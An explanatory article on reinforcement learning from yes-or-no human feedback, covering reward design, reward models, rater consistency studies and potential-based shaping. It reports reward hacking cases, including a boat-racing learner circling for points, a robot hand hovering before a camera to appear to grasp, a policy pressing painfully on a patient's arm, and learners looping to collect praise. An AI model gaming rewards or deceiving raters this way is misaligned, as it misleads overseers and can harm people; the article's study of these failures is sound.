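# Reinforcement learning from yes-or-no human judgements of progress

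## Yes-or-no judgements in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a signal about how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to get better signals. Usually the signal is calculated with a programmer's formula, but it can also come from a person who watches the system and judges, yes or no, whether what it did advanced the goal. Pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply gives roughly this kind of judgement. Commercial chat systems often accept only that or a choice between two replies, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

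The *learner* is the system being trained, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model (a program that produces text). The *rater* is the person who judges the learner. In papers, the rater is also called a trainer, teacher, annotator or labeller.

### A robot, a wall and a charging point

A small example illustrates the terms. A robot (R) stands on a grid four squares wide and three high and has to reach a charging point (C) on the far side of a wall (#).

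```
.  .  .  .
.  .  #  .
.  R  #  C
```

On each move the robot goes one square up, down, left or right. If it runs into the wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. The charger is two squares away in a straight line, but the robot has to go around the top of the wall to reach it. The shortest route takes six moves: up, up, right, right, down, down.

The robot's square is its *state*, and each move is an *action*. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, which is a number, such as 1 for the move that reaches the charger and 0 for any other. Other rewards would also work. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives the simplest grid reward as −1 for each time step and 1 for reaching the goal, so each wasted move lowers the total reward. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action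 in each state. One run from start to finish is an *attempt*, which most papers call an episode or trajectory.

The *return* of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the six-move route has a return of 0.9⁵, or 0.590, since the only reward arrives on the sixth move. If the robot first steps left and then takes the shortest route from there, it needs eight moves and the return drops to 0.9⁷, or 0.478.

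*Value* is the return that the learner can expect on average. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out its two standard forms. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the learner follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and follows the policy after that, so it equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The difference between them is the *advantage* of the action, or how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in the same state:

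A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the robot's policy goes up from the starting square half the time and left half the time, then takes the shortest route that does not return to the start. Q is then 0.590 for up and 0.478 for left. V is their average, 0.534, so the advantage is +0.056 for up and −0.056 for left. Many algorithms in effect estimate these differences and shift probability towards actions with positive ones.

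The same vocabulary applies to language models, with some changes that Lambert (2025) lists in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Usually, the state is a prompt and the action is the entire reply. The reply gets a single reward, nothing follows it, and developers turn off discounting by setting γ to 1. The policy also starts from a model that already writes fluently, whereas the robot on the grid starts by moving at random. When a model works through a task over many turns, there are again many states and actions.

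### Why a reward is hard to write

On the grid, the reward takes one line of code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give a harder case, a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be computed from the robot's sensors, and it is far from clear which camera images and joint positions amount to a properly scrambled egg. Metz and colleagues go further and argue that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem.

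Programmers therefore tend to reward a proxy, something easy to measure that usually accompanies the goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which learners did well on the proxy without achieving the goal. The best known is from 2016, when researchers trained a learner on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The learner found a lagoon where it could circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, the learner scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

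Rewarding only the goal itself would remedy this, but it often leaves the learner with nothing to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, the final goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but it happens so seldom that rewarding it alone gives no usable signal, so researchers commonly train on game score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring entries stayed in the early levels killing monsters.

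Language models can now write reward code and revise it based on the results, and their rewards typically outperform human-written ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems and finds that a high score does not guarantee the intended behaviour. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and raters found all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards did about as well. Another policy, trained to scratch a simulated patient's itch, scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the behaviour, and both had co-written the paper, but the force on the arm does not depend on their ratings.

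Hand-written rewards can still be useful, since human judgement can supplement them instead of replacing them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a human-written proxy reward and uses human preferences to correct it. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, this method clearly beat learning a reward from preferences alone.

### What changes with a yes or a no

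A rater who answers "did that advance the goal?" only has to recognise progress, without expressing the goal in terms of sensors or anything else. Christiano and colleagues see this as the main attraction of human feedback, because people can recognise many behaviours that they could neither specify nor perform. Najar and Chetouani add the practical advantage that a yes or no evaluates an action directly. On the grid, by contrast, the reward at the charger affects how the robot values its first move only after the robot has worked out the value of every square in between.

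Each judgement carries little information. If the robot steps left from the start and the rater says no, the robot still has three other directions to try. A yes to "up" ends the search in that square, provided the rater is right. The judgement also doesn't show how much progress a move made, so the robot gets the same yes for its first useful move as for reaching the charger. An algorithm has to turn the answer into a quantity before it can learn from it, and researchers disagree about whether a yes should represent a reward, a value or an advantage.

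Judgements also differ in how much behaviour they cover. Metz and colleagues describe a spectrum from single actions through segments and whole attempts to the learner's general behaviour. A rater might approve the robot's first move up. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that Advise, an early algorithm of this kind, takes "right" or "wrong" for each action and keeps a separate count for every pair of state and action. The rater might instead approve a longer stretch, such as getting over the wall. A judgement on one step of a longer task or piece of reasoning is a *step label*. Or the rater might wait until the robot has stopped and give a single *verdict* on the whole attempt. With a language model, the range runs from single words through steps of reasoning to a completed task.

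### Other things a person could provide

A *score* has more than two levels, such as a rating out of 10 for the robot's attempt. It can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but the rater has to decide what a 6 means. Some scores are continuous. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes reward sketching, in which people give a running signal of progress towards the goal while they watch.

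In a *comparison*, the rater sees two behaviours and picks the better one. Like a yes-or-no judgement, this has two possible answers, but it gives the learner different information. Suppose two attempts fail, but the one that ends at the top of the wall comes closer to succeeding than the one that ends in the bottom left corner. If the rater judges each attempt separately, both get a no, and the learner does not find out which came closer. If the rater compares them, the learner finds out that the first was better but not that both failed. A yes-or-no judgement also requires a standard for what counts as progress, while a comparison requires only the two behaviours.

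A *correction* names the action the learner should have taken, such as "up, not left". The robot then doesn't have to try the remaining directions, though Najar and Chetouani point out that the designer must build a way for people to refer to each possible action. In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task, for instance by steering the robot around the wall with a joystick. Demonstrations give the learner the most information of any feedback on this list, but they also require the most from the person. They fail where people cannot do the task, as with Christiano and colleagues' example of a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human one. How reliably people give each kind of feedback is a separate matter from how much information it contains.

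One line of work treats each of these as a choice from a set of options, where the person is more likely to choose an option the more reward it leads to. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this framework for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and an off switch. A person who switches the robot off is treated as choosing a halted robot over one that carries on. On this view, even a "no" implies a comparison with an alternative that the person hasn't stated.

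### Reward models

A learner may need far more feedback than any person could give. Christiano and colleagues worked with systems that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a person watch all of it would have been too expensive. They therefore trained a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict how a person would judge behaviour that nobody has judged.

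They used comparisons. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, and the total for the clip, R, gave the predicted chance that a rater would prefer it:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the predicted odds of a rater choosing either one are even. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip about a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards, and raters compare clips of the new behaviour. The method learned most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games that the team tried, with feedback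 on less than 1 per cent of the learner's experience and at most about five hours of human time per task.

The same idea works for yes-or-no judgements, with the model predicting the chance of a yes. The formula above still applies if a fixed total of zero replaces the second clip's total: P(yes) = exp(R) / (exp(R) + 1). Zero represents the rater's standard, the point at which a yes and a no are equally likely. On the grid, such a model might learn from a few dozen judged moves that going up beside the wall tends to earn a yes, and keep rewarding that move after the rater has left. It would equally reward moves that the rater approved by mistake.

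### Ambiguous, rare and sometimes wrong

Three difficulties recur wherever people train learners this way. The first is that judgements are ambiguous. When the robot takes its first step up, its straight-line distance from the charger grows from 2 squares to about 2.24, while the remaining route shrinks from six moves to five. A rater who looks at distance says no, and one who looks at the route says yes. It may also be unclear which behaviour the answer refers to. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that human feedback always comes with a delay and might concern one state or the whole preceding sequence.

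Judgements are also rare, because people tire and have to be paid. When they judge only whole attempts, informative answers can be even rarer. A robot that picks among the four directions at random will follow the six-move route once in 4,096 tries on average. If every attempt stops after six moves, the rater will typically say no thousands of times before the first yes, and the learner will get the same signal from each of those failures.

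Judgements are sometimes wrong, and raters differ. A *false yes* is approval of behaviour that did not advance the goal, and a *false no* is rejection of behaviour that did. Some errors are slips, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming in their reward model that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Other errors occur because the rater's view is misleading. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

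*Agreement*, how often two raters (or one rater at two times) give the same judgement, depends partly on the question. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' graded ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task and at 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. Two raters are too few to estimate how large that gap is in general, but a rater asked whether something "advanced the goal" may interpret this as either question.

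## How consistently people judge with yes or no, scores and comparisons

Many systems that learn from human evaluations accept only a yes or a no, although people are used to giving marks out of ten. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) attribute this restriction to a belief that scores are noisy and unstable, and that limiting people to two options reduces the noise. Testing that belief requires a measure of how often judgements match, and the result depends on which measure is used.

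### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of judgements that match. It overstates the consistency of raters who nearly always say yes, because two of them would usually match even if neither looked at the learner. Three common statistics correct for this.

*Cohen's kappa* compares the raw agreement of two raters, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

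Chance agreement is what we would expect if each rater said yes as often as they actually did, but to items picked at random. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 moves by the robot on the grid and agree on 90. If each says yes to 50 moves, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If each says yes to 90 moves, pₑ rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. The raters still disagree on ten moves, but each now says no to only ten, and the other agrees on only five of those.

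*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between judgements drawn at random from everyone's pooled answers. It works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it can count a 7 against an 8 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9. For two raters making yes-or-no judgements, it is close to kappa.

*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula as kappa but a different pₑ, the agreement expected by chance. For yes or no, pₑ is 2q(1 − q), where q is the two raters' average share of yes. The reasoning is that people guess only on hard items, and that a lopsided split suggests few items were hard. As answers become more lopsided, pₑ therefore falls, whereas in kappa it rises.

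| How the raters answer | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each says yes to 50 moves | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each says yes to 90 moves | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| One says yes to 10 moves, the other to none | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The last row matters for reinforcement learning because most early attempts fail. A rater who always clicks "no" without looking would agree with a careful colleague 90 per cent of the time, and the pair's AC1 would be 0.89. Kappa is low in this case, but it is also lower for careful raters whenever one answer is rare. Readers can tell the two cases apart if researchers publish the share of yes answers alongside the statistic.

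These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Two raters who both judge the robot by its straight-line distance from the charger will agree with each other, but both will wrongly reject its first useful move.

### The same clips, judged twice

Yu and colleagues recruited 90 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them three-second clips of a real robot trying to press a green button. Each clip contained one movement of the arm. Half the workers clicked "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other half picked a number from 0 to 10. Everyone judged 200 clips, and the second 100 repeated the first 100. The researchers did not tell the workers about the repetition, and three roboticists who tried the task beforehand had not noticed it.

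The yes-or-no group gave the same answer both times on 76.3 per cent of clips, while the scoring group repeated its exact score on only 25.2 per cent. Exact matches understate the scoring group's consistency, because moving from 7 to 8 is only a small change in judgement. When the researchers counted scores within two points as equal, the group's self-agreement rose to 77.7 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the yes-or-no figure.

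These figures are raw, and chance raises some of them more than others. The table also shows the figure a person would get by clicking options at random with equal probability, and the result of using that figure as pₑ in kappa's formula.

| Format and rule for a match | Same judgement twice | Random clicking | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Score, exact match | 25.2% | 9% | 0.18 |
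| Score, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% | 0.44 |
| Score, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% | 0.63 |

The correction is rough, since real raters do not use every option equally. Still, the ranking of the two formats depends on how large a change in score one is willing to ignore. The first row should perhaps worry designers more, because people contradicted themselves on nearly a quarter of the clips, even though Yu and colleagues chose the task because it was easy to understand.

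The researchers also compared the distribution of each person's judgements with that of every other person in the same group. On average, a yes-or-no rater differed significantly from 58 per cent of the others, and a scorer from 84 per cent. This test detects differences in how generous or strict raters are, but it does not compare their judgements of individual clips. Two people who each approved half the clips would count as similar even if they had approved opposite halves.

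Consistent judgements are useful only if they track something the learner needs. Yu and colleagues could calculate how good the movement in each clip was, and they correlated people's judgements with three quantities that existing algorithms try to estimate: the action's advantage, its Q-value as a share of the total for all actions in that state, and its rank among those actions. They found no significant difference between how well yes-or-no judgements and scores correlated with any of the three. With 45 people in each group, they could have missed a modest difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that scores are the poorer guide.

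### Turning scores back into yes and no

Scores proved most useful after processing, because people use a scale differently. A generous rater may give scores only from 6 to 10 and mean a 6 as a no, but a fixed cutoff at 5 would turn every score into a yes. Yu and colleagues therefore built a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), which finds a separate cutoff for each rater.

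STEADY first splits a rater's opening 20 scores into a high group, above that rater's average, and a low group. It then places each new score in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. If the new score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY also swaps the lowest score in the high group with the highest score in the low group. A score in the high group counts as a yes. Each score also gets a weight, which is larger if the score lies on the side of its group's centre away from the other group, and smaller if it lies on the nearer side. The learner receives the weighted yes or no instead of the raw score.

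To test STEADY, the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's judgements, using an algorithm that treats human feedback as reward, and ran each policy ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Policies trained on scores with STEADY had average returns 4.22 higher than those trained on yes-or-no judgements, 5.12 higher than those trained on raw scores, and 4.99 higher than those trained on scores cut at the midpoint. Without the filter, scores therefore did slightly worse than yes-or-no judgements.

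The comparison somewhat favours STEADY, because Yu and colleagues already had these judgements when they developed it, and they made no comparable adjustment for lenient and strict raters in the yes-or-no group. The workers also judged recordings, so they never had to keep up with a learner that changed in response to their judgements.

### Standards that drift

On the repeated clips, 33 of the 45 yes-or-no raters and 41 of the 45 scorers shifted their average by more than a small threshold in the second half of the session, and most of them became more generous. After correction for the number of tests, the shift was statistically significant for 15 yes-or-no raters and 27 scorers. These shifts happened within about half an hour, while the robot's behaviour stayed exactly the same. During training, a learner could not distinguish a more lenient rater from an improvement in its own behaviour.

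People score the same item less consistently when more time passes between ratings. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked crowdworkers to rate how positive or negative English words and phrases were, on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. They showed 180 of the terms to the same workers twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. Workers gave a different score on 37 per cent of these repeats, and did so more often after longer intervals. The changed scores differed by 1.27 points on average. The researchers had excluded anyone who did badly on check questions, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the changes.

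A rater's standard can drift only if the rater had one to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters of language-model output often have none and make up an answer because the task demands one. In their most striking example, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The argument applies less well to a robot and a button, where the rater's answer can be factually right or wrong.

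It is harder to establish how common such swings are. Ghafouri and colleagues examined people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various chatbot requests were. When one person rated two similar requests, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 35.7 per cent of cases. That figure overstates the problem, because in more than half of the cases the requests differed in ways that should change the score. Among requests that meant the same thing, 29 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. Less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove this bias.

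A yes-or-no format would hide some of these swings but not others. One person scored the same neutral reply, about whether Kanye West is a good role model, at 87 and then at 54. If scores above 50 counted as yes, both would be a yes, but the greeting that got 10 and then 100 would have changed from no to yes.

### Do comparisons hold steadier?

Comparing items doesn't require a standard of what counts as good, so comparisons should drift less. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found evidence for this with best–worst scaling, in which a person sees four items and picks the highest and the lowest, which settles five of the six pairings. To measure reliability, they split all the judgements randomly into two halves, ranked the 3,207 terms from each half, and correlated the rankings. With the same total number of judgements, the correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the nine-point scale.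 Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30 per cent as many judgements. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for the nine-point scale.

Results for machine translation were less favourable to comparisons. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 students rate German-to-English translations from 1 to 5, while another 14 chose between two translations of the same sentence or declared no preference. Agreement between raters, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was low in both groups, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Restating each rating relative to that rater's own average and spread, an adjustment that has no equivalent for comparisons, raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28. The increase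 suggests that part of the disagreement arose because some raters were stricter than others.

Individual raters seemed more consistent when comparing translations than when scoring them, with an average alpha of 0.51 against 0.40, but there were too few raters for the difference to be statistically significant. The students found comparisons slightly easier. They struggled most with comparisons when the two translations were similar or similarly bad, while they found ratings difficult because they had to weigh one kind of error against another.

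These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured the reliability of averages over many workers, while Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement between individual judgements. Judging whether "good" is more positive than "fine" is also simpler than choosing between two long sentences with errors in different places.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of feedback, and the model trained on ratings did better. Its predictions correlated with a standard measure of translation error at −0.22, compared with −0.13 for the model trained on comparisons (a perfect predictor would approach −1). Training the translation system with the ratings model raised its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 27.0 to 28.1. Training it with the comparisons model raised the score to 27.8. Human consistency cannot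 be the whole reason, because nearly the same gap appeared with simulated, error-free feedback. Ratings also indicate how good a translation is, which a choice between two does not.

### How many levels?

If scores contain more information and two options are easier to use, a scale with a few levels might work best. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried scales with two to eight levels on a simulated running robot. Three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. The researchers attribute the decline at eight to the difficulty of giving each level a clear meaning. The evidence is thin because one person, a co-author, did all the rating, and each scale had only three training runs.

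Their simulated raters, programs that assigned ratings from the true reward without error, also cast doubt on that explanation. More levels helped on one simulated robot and hurt on another, even though a program applies the scale the same way every time. Part of the problem with a fine scale therefore seems to come from the learning algorithm. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* supports this with simulated tests in which White and colleagues' algorithm got worse as the number of levels changed, while a method that uses only the order of the levels stayed stable.

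In the same work, eight people chose how many levels to use when rating simulated robots. They used between 4 and 12, so nobody chose just yes or no, although some people used certain levels only once. They reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but there was no yes-or-no group to compare them with, so we can't tell which format is easier.

In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) rated questions that reviewers and language models had asked about scientific papers, on criteria such as whether a question drew on specific evidence in the paper. In a pilot with a scale from 1 to 5, more than 85 per cent of their ratings were a 1 or a 5, and they switched to yes or no. The researchers did the rating themselves and had a clear idea of each criterion. For criteria like these, a five-point scale adds little information, but how far a robot's movement advanced a task is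 more naturally a matter of degree.

Comparisons can also record the strength of a preference. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of paths for a robot serving a drink. People either picked one (or "about equal") or moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one path. In two studies with 18 and 14 people, reward models trained on ten slider answers predicted the same person's later answers better than models trained on ten plain choices. Those later answers were also slider positions, which may have given the slider an advantage. People found plain choices slightly easier and were about equally satisfied with the robot's final path either way.

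### What simulated raters leave out

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of formats, used simulated feedback rather than human judgements. It tested six kinds of feedback, including scores from 1 to 10, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, across ten simulated control and driving tasks. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, which are commonly assumed to be the best choice. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on scores and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions of which kinds of situation are good or bad.

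The simulation did not include yes-or-no judgements. More importantly, the researchers had to assume in advance how error-prone each format was. They applied random errors of comparable size to every kind of feedback, with errors in comparisons falling mainly on close calls. This can show how much a given amount of inconsistency harms each format, but not how inconsistent people are with each one. The simulated raters also never tired or became more lenient halfway through, unlike most of the workers who watched the robot press a button.

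### Information, effort and consistency

White and colleagues compared yes-or-no judgements directly with comparisons. Twenty participants spent 30 minutes with each format, judging clips of simulated robots one to two seconds long. They gave about 14 yes-or-no judgements a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging. Policies trained on yes-or-no judgements performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Much of the difference in speed arises because each comparison involves two clips. Participants viewed more clips per minute when making comparisons, about 17.

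Yes-or-no answers, scores and comparisons can be compared by how much information they carry, measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in an answer to a question whose two answers are equally likely. A yes or no carries at most one bit, as does a choice between two clips, while a score from 0 to 10 can carry about 3.5. Errors reduce all of these amounts. Suppose that Yu and colleagues' yes-or-no raters had fixed opinions and slipped at random. To give the same answer twice 76.3 per cent of the time, they would have to slip on about 14 per cent of answers. Each judgement would then carry at most about 0.42 bits, and less if yes and no were not equally common.

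At 14 yes-or-no judgements a minute, that makes about 5.9 bits a minute. Comparisons, at 8.7 a minute, would carry as much information only if people made mistakes on no more than about 6 per cent of them. This break-even point is only an illustration, because the calculation combines two different tasks. We don't know whether people are that much more consistent with comparisons than with yes or no. White and colleagues timed both formats but didn't measure consistency, and Kreutzer and colleagues' study of consistency didn't include yes-or-no judgements.

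Scores give more information than yes-or-no answers, and Yu and colleagues' scorers needed on average only about half a minute longer than the yes-or-no group over a half-hour session. But much of the extra information reflects how a particular person uses the scale, and scores trained the robot better than yes-or-no answers only after STEADY adjusted for this.

The value of each format also changes as the learner improves. On the running robot, comparisons took more than twice as long as yes-or-no judgements, mainly because the two clips often looked alike. A yes-or-no rater can give both clips the same answer, which is quicker but doesn't help the learner tell them apart. White and colleagues therefore suggest starting with ratings, to find roughly the right behaviour quickly, and then moving to comparisons to refine it.

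## What a yes can mean

A rater's yes can be ambiguous even when the rater is consistent. "That was progress" might refer to where the robot has ended up, the move it chose, or how that move compares with what it usually does. The same move can get a yes under one reading and a no under another, so a learner built on the wrong reading may learn behaviour the rater never wanted.

### Closer, right, or better than usual

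A yes may mean that the learner is now *closer* to the goal. The rater then has some measure of how near each state s is to the goal, called a *potential* and written Φ(s), and approves a move to the next state s′ if it raises the potential:

Φ(s′) > Φ(s)

On the grid, Φ could be minus the straight-line distance to the charger, or minus the number of moves left on the shortest route.

A yes may instead mean that the learner took the *right action*, so that nothing else it could have done in that state would have been better. If Q*(s, a) is the expected return when the learner takes action a and then acts perfectly, the condition is:

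Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b) for every other action b

Or a yes may mean that the action was *better than usual* for this learner, which makes it a statement about the sign of the advantage:

A(s, a) > 0

The advantage depends on the learner's current policy, so the correct answer can change as the learner improves.

The robot's eight-move detour distinguishes the three meanings. The robot steps left, climbs the left-hand column, crosses the top and comes down to the charger. Two robots might take that first step. One, the stuck robot, always pushes right, into the wall, from the starting square, but from any other square it takes the shortest route that avoids the start. The other, the trained robot, takes the shortest route from every square.

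| Move | Closer in a straight line? | Closer by route? | Right action? | Better than usual for the stuck robot? | Better than usual for the trained robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up from the start | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (+0.590) | No change (0) |
| Left from the start | No | No | No | Yes (+0.478) | No (−0.112) |
| Back down to the start | Yes | No | No | No (−0.656) | No (−0.125) |

The step left takes the robot further from the charger by either measure, and going up would have been better. But for the stuck robot, the step left is still a large improvement, because it eventually leads to the charger and pushing against the wall never does. A rater who wants to encourage the robot would approve the step now and reject it later, once the robot knows the direct route.

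"Closer by route" and "right action" agree here only because every useful move shortens the route by exactly one. If the robot could also jump two squares, a single step would still bring it closer but would not be the best choice.

People can also share a goal but disagree about what counts as "closer" to it. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the only three cards out of twelve that were all alike or all different on each of four features. A failed attempt could come close by including cards from the solution or by satisfying the rule on most features. The scores suggested that nine people cared only about the solution cards, seven only about the features, and 20 about both. In simulations, models trained on some of these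 strategies learned the game significantly better than models trained on others, though all the strategies were reasonable.

### Collecting praise in circles

The simplest way to use a yes is to count it as a reward of +1 and let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the total. Suppose the rater approves every move that shortens the route, and a no counts as zero. A robot that goes straight to the charger collects six yeses, worth 4.69 with γ = 0.9. A robot that steps up, back down, up again and so on gets a yes on every other move for ever, which is worth more:

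1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26

The best policy for this robot is never to charge, even though the rater has made no mistakes.

Counting each no as −1 removes the net reward for this particular loop, because the no for each step down cancels the yes for a step up. This works only while the rater keeps to one standard. A rater who approves the step up because it shortens the route, and the step down because it shortens the straight-line distance, rewards the robot twice per loop.

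In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) call this the *positive circuits* problem. It arises in tasks that end at the goal, where success stops any further praise. With γ = 1, any loop with a positive total reward has an infinite return, which no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed. With γ = 0.99, a loop that gives 0.5 per move still has a return of about 50.

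Raters tend to be generous, which makes such loops likely. Knox and Stone reviewed 46 people who had trained learners in two earlier experiments. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the generous raters had trained learners that cleared fewer than ten lines per game of Tetris.

To see how this affects a learner, Knox and Stone took reward models fitted to feedback from 19 of those people, who had trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. They trained new learners on each model with different values of γ. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. However, the people had been training a learner that considered only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to one that also considered future reward.

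In the next experiment, 42 people trained a robot live on a 30-square grid, so they could adjust their feedback to its behaviour. They used one key for reward and another for punishment. The researchers randomly assigned each person a learner with γ, the weight given to future reward, set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Robots with a higher γ reached the goal less often. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most raters punished more than they rewarded, and one person training at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. But 35 of the 42 resulting reward models still contained a loop of moves with a positive total reward, including the models from half of the raters who had mainly punished.

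One remedy is to set γ to 0, so that the learner picks the action with the highest predicted immediate reward. The learner then treats praise as a judgement of the action and does not pursue future praise. The drawback is that the rater has to teach every move, because the learner does not work out which moves lead to a goal.

The other remedy is to stop the task from ending. If the robot returns to the start whenever it reaches the charger, the direct route earns a yes on every move, worth 10 in total with γ = 0.9, and pacing up and down still earns only 5.26. When Knox and Stone repeated the live experiment this way, far-sighted learners did about as well as short-sighted ones, except at γ = 1. The far-sighted learners had also learned something about the goal itself. After the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with γ = 0.99 found another way to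 the goal, compared with 1 of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values.

This remedy worked less well with an algorithm that mainly updates its estimates for nearby states, as algorithms for large tasks usually do. Robots using that algorithm needed 272 moves on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for robots that updated every state. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made the familiar squares look better than distant ones the robot had never evaluated.

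### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Programmers had met the same problem with rewards they wrote themselves. They often add rewards for partial progress to speed up learning, which is called *reward shaping*. In a case from 1998, a learner was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal and was rewarded for progress towards it. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the rewards indefinitely.

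Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. It pays the learner for the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this removes the incentive to circle, add up the extra rewards over an attempt that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discounting each by its delay:

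[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. If the potential at the goal is zero, the total for a successful attempt is −Φ(s₀), whichever route the learner takes. An endless loop has the same total when γ is below 1, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero.

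On the grid, let Φ be minus the number of moves left, so the start has a potential of −6. With γ = 0.9, the first step up earns 0.9 × (−5) + 6 = 1.5, and stepping back down earns −0.4. The discounted extra rewards total exactly 6 whether the robot paces between the two squares for ever or takes the direct route. They therefore favour neither, and the ordinary reward at the charger, worth 0.59 when discounted to the start, makes charging the better choice.

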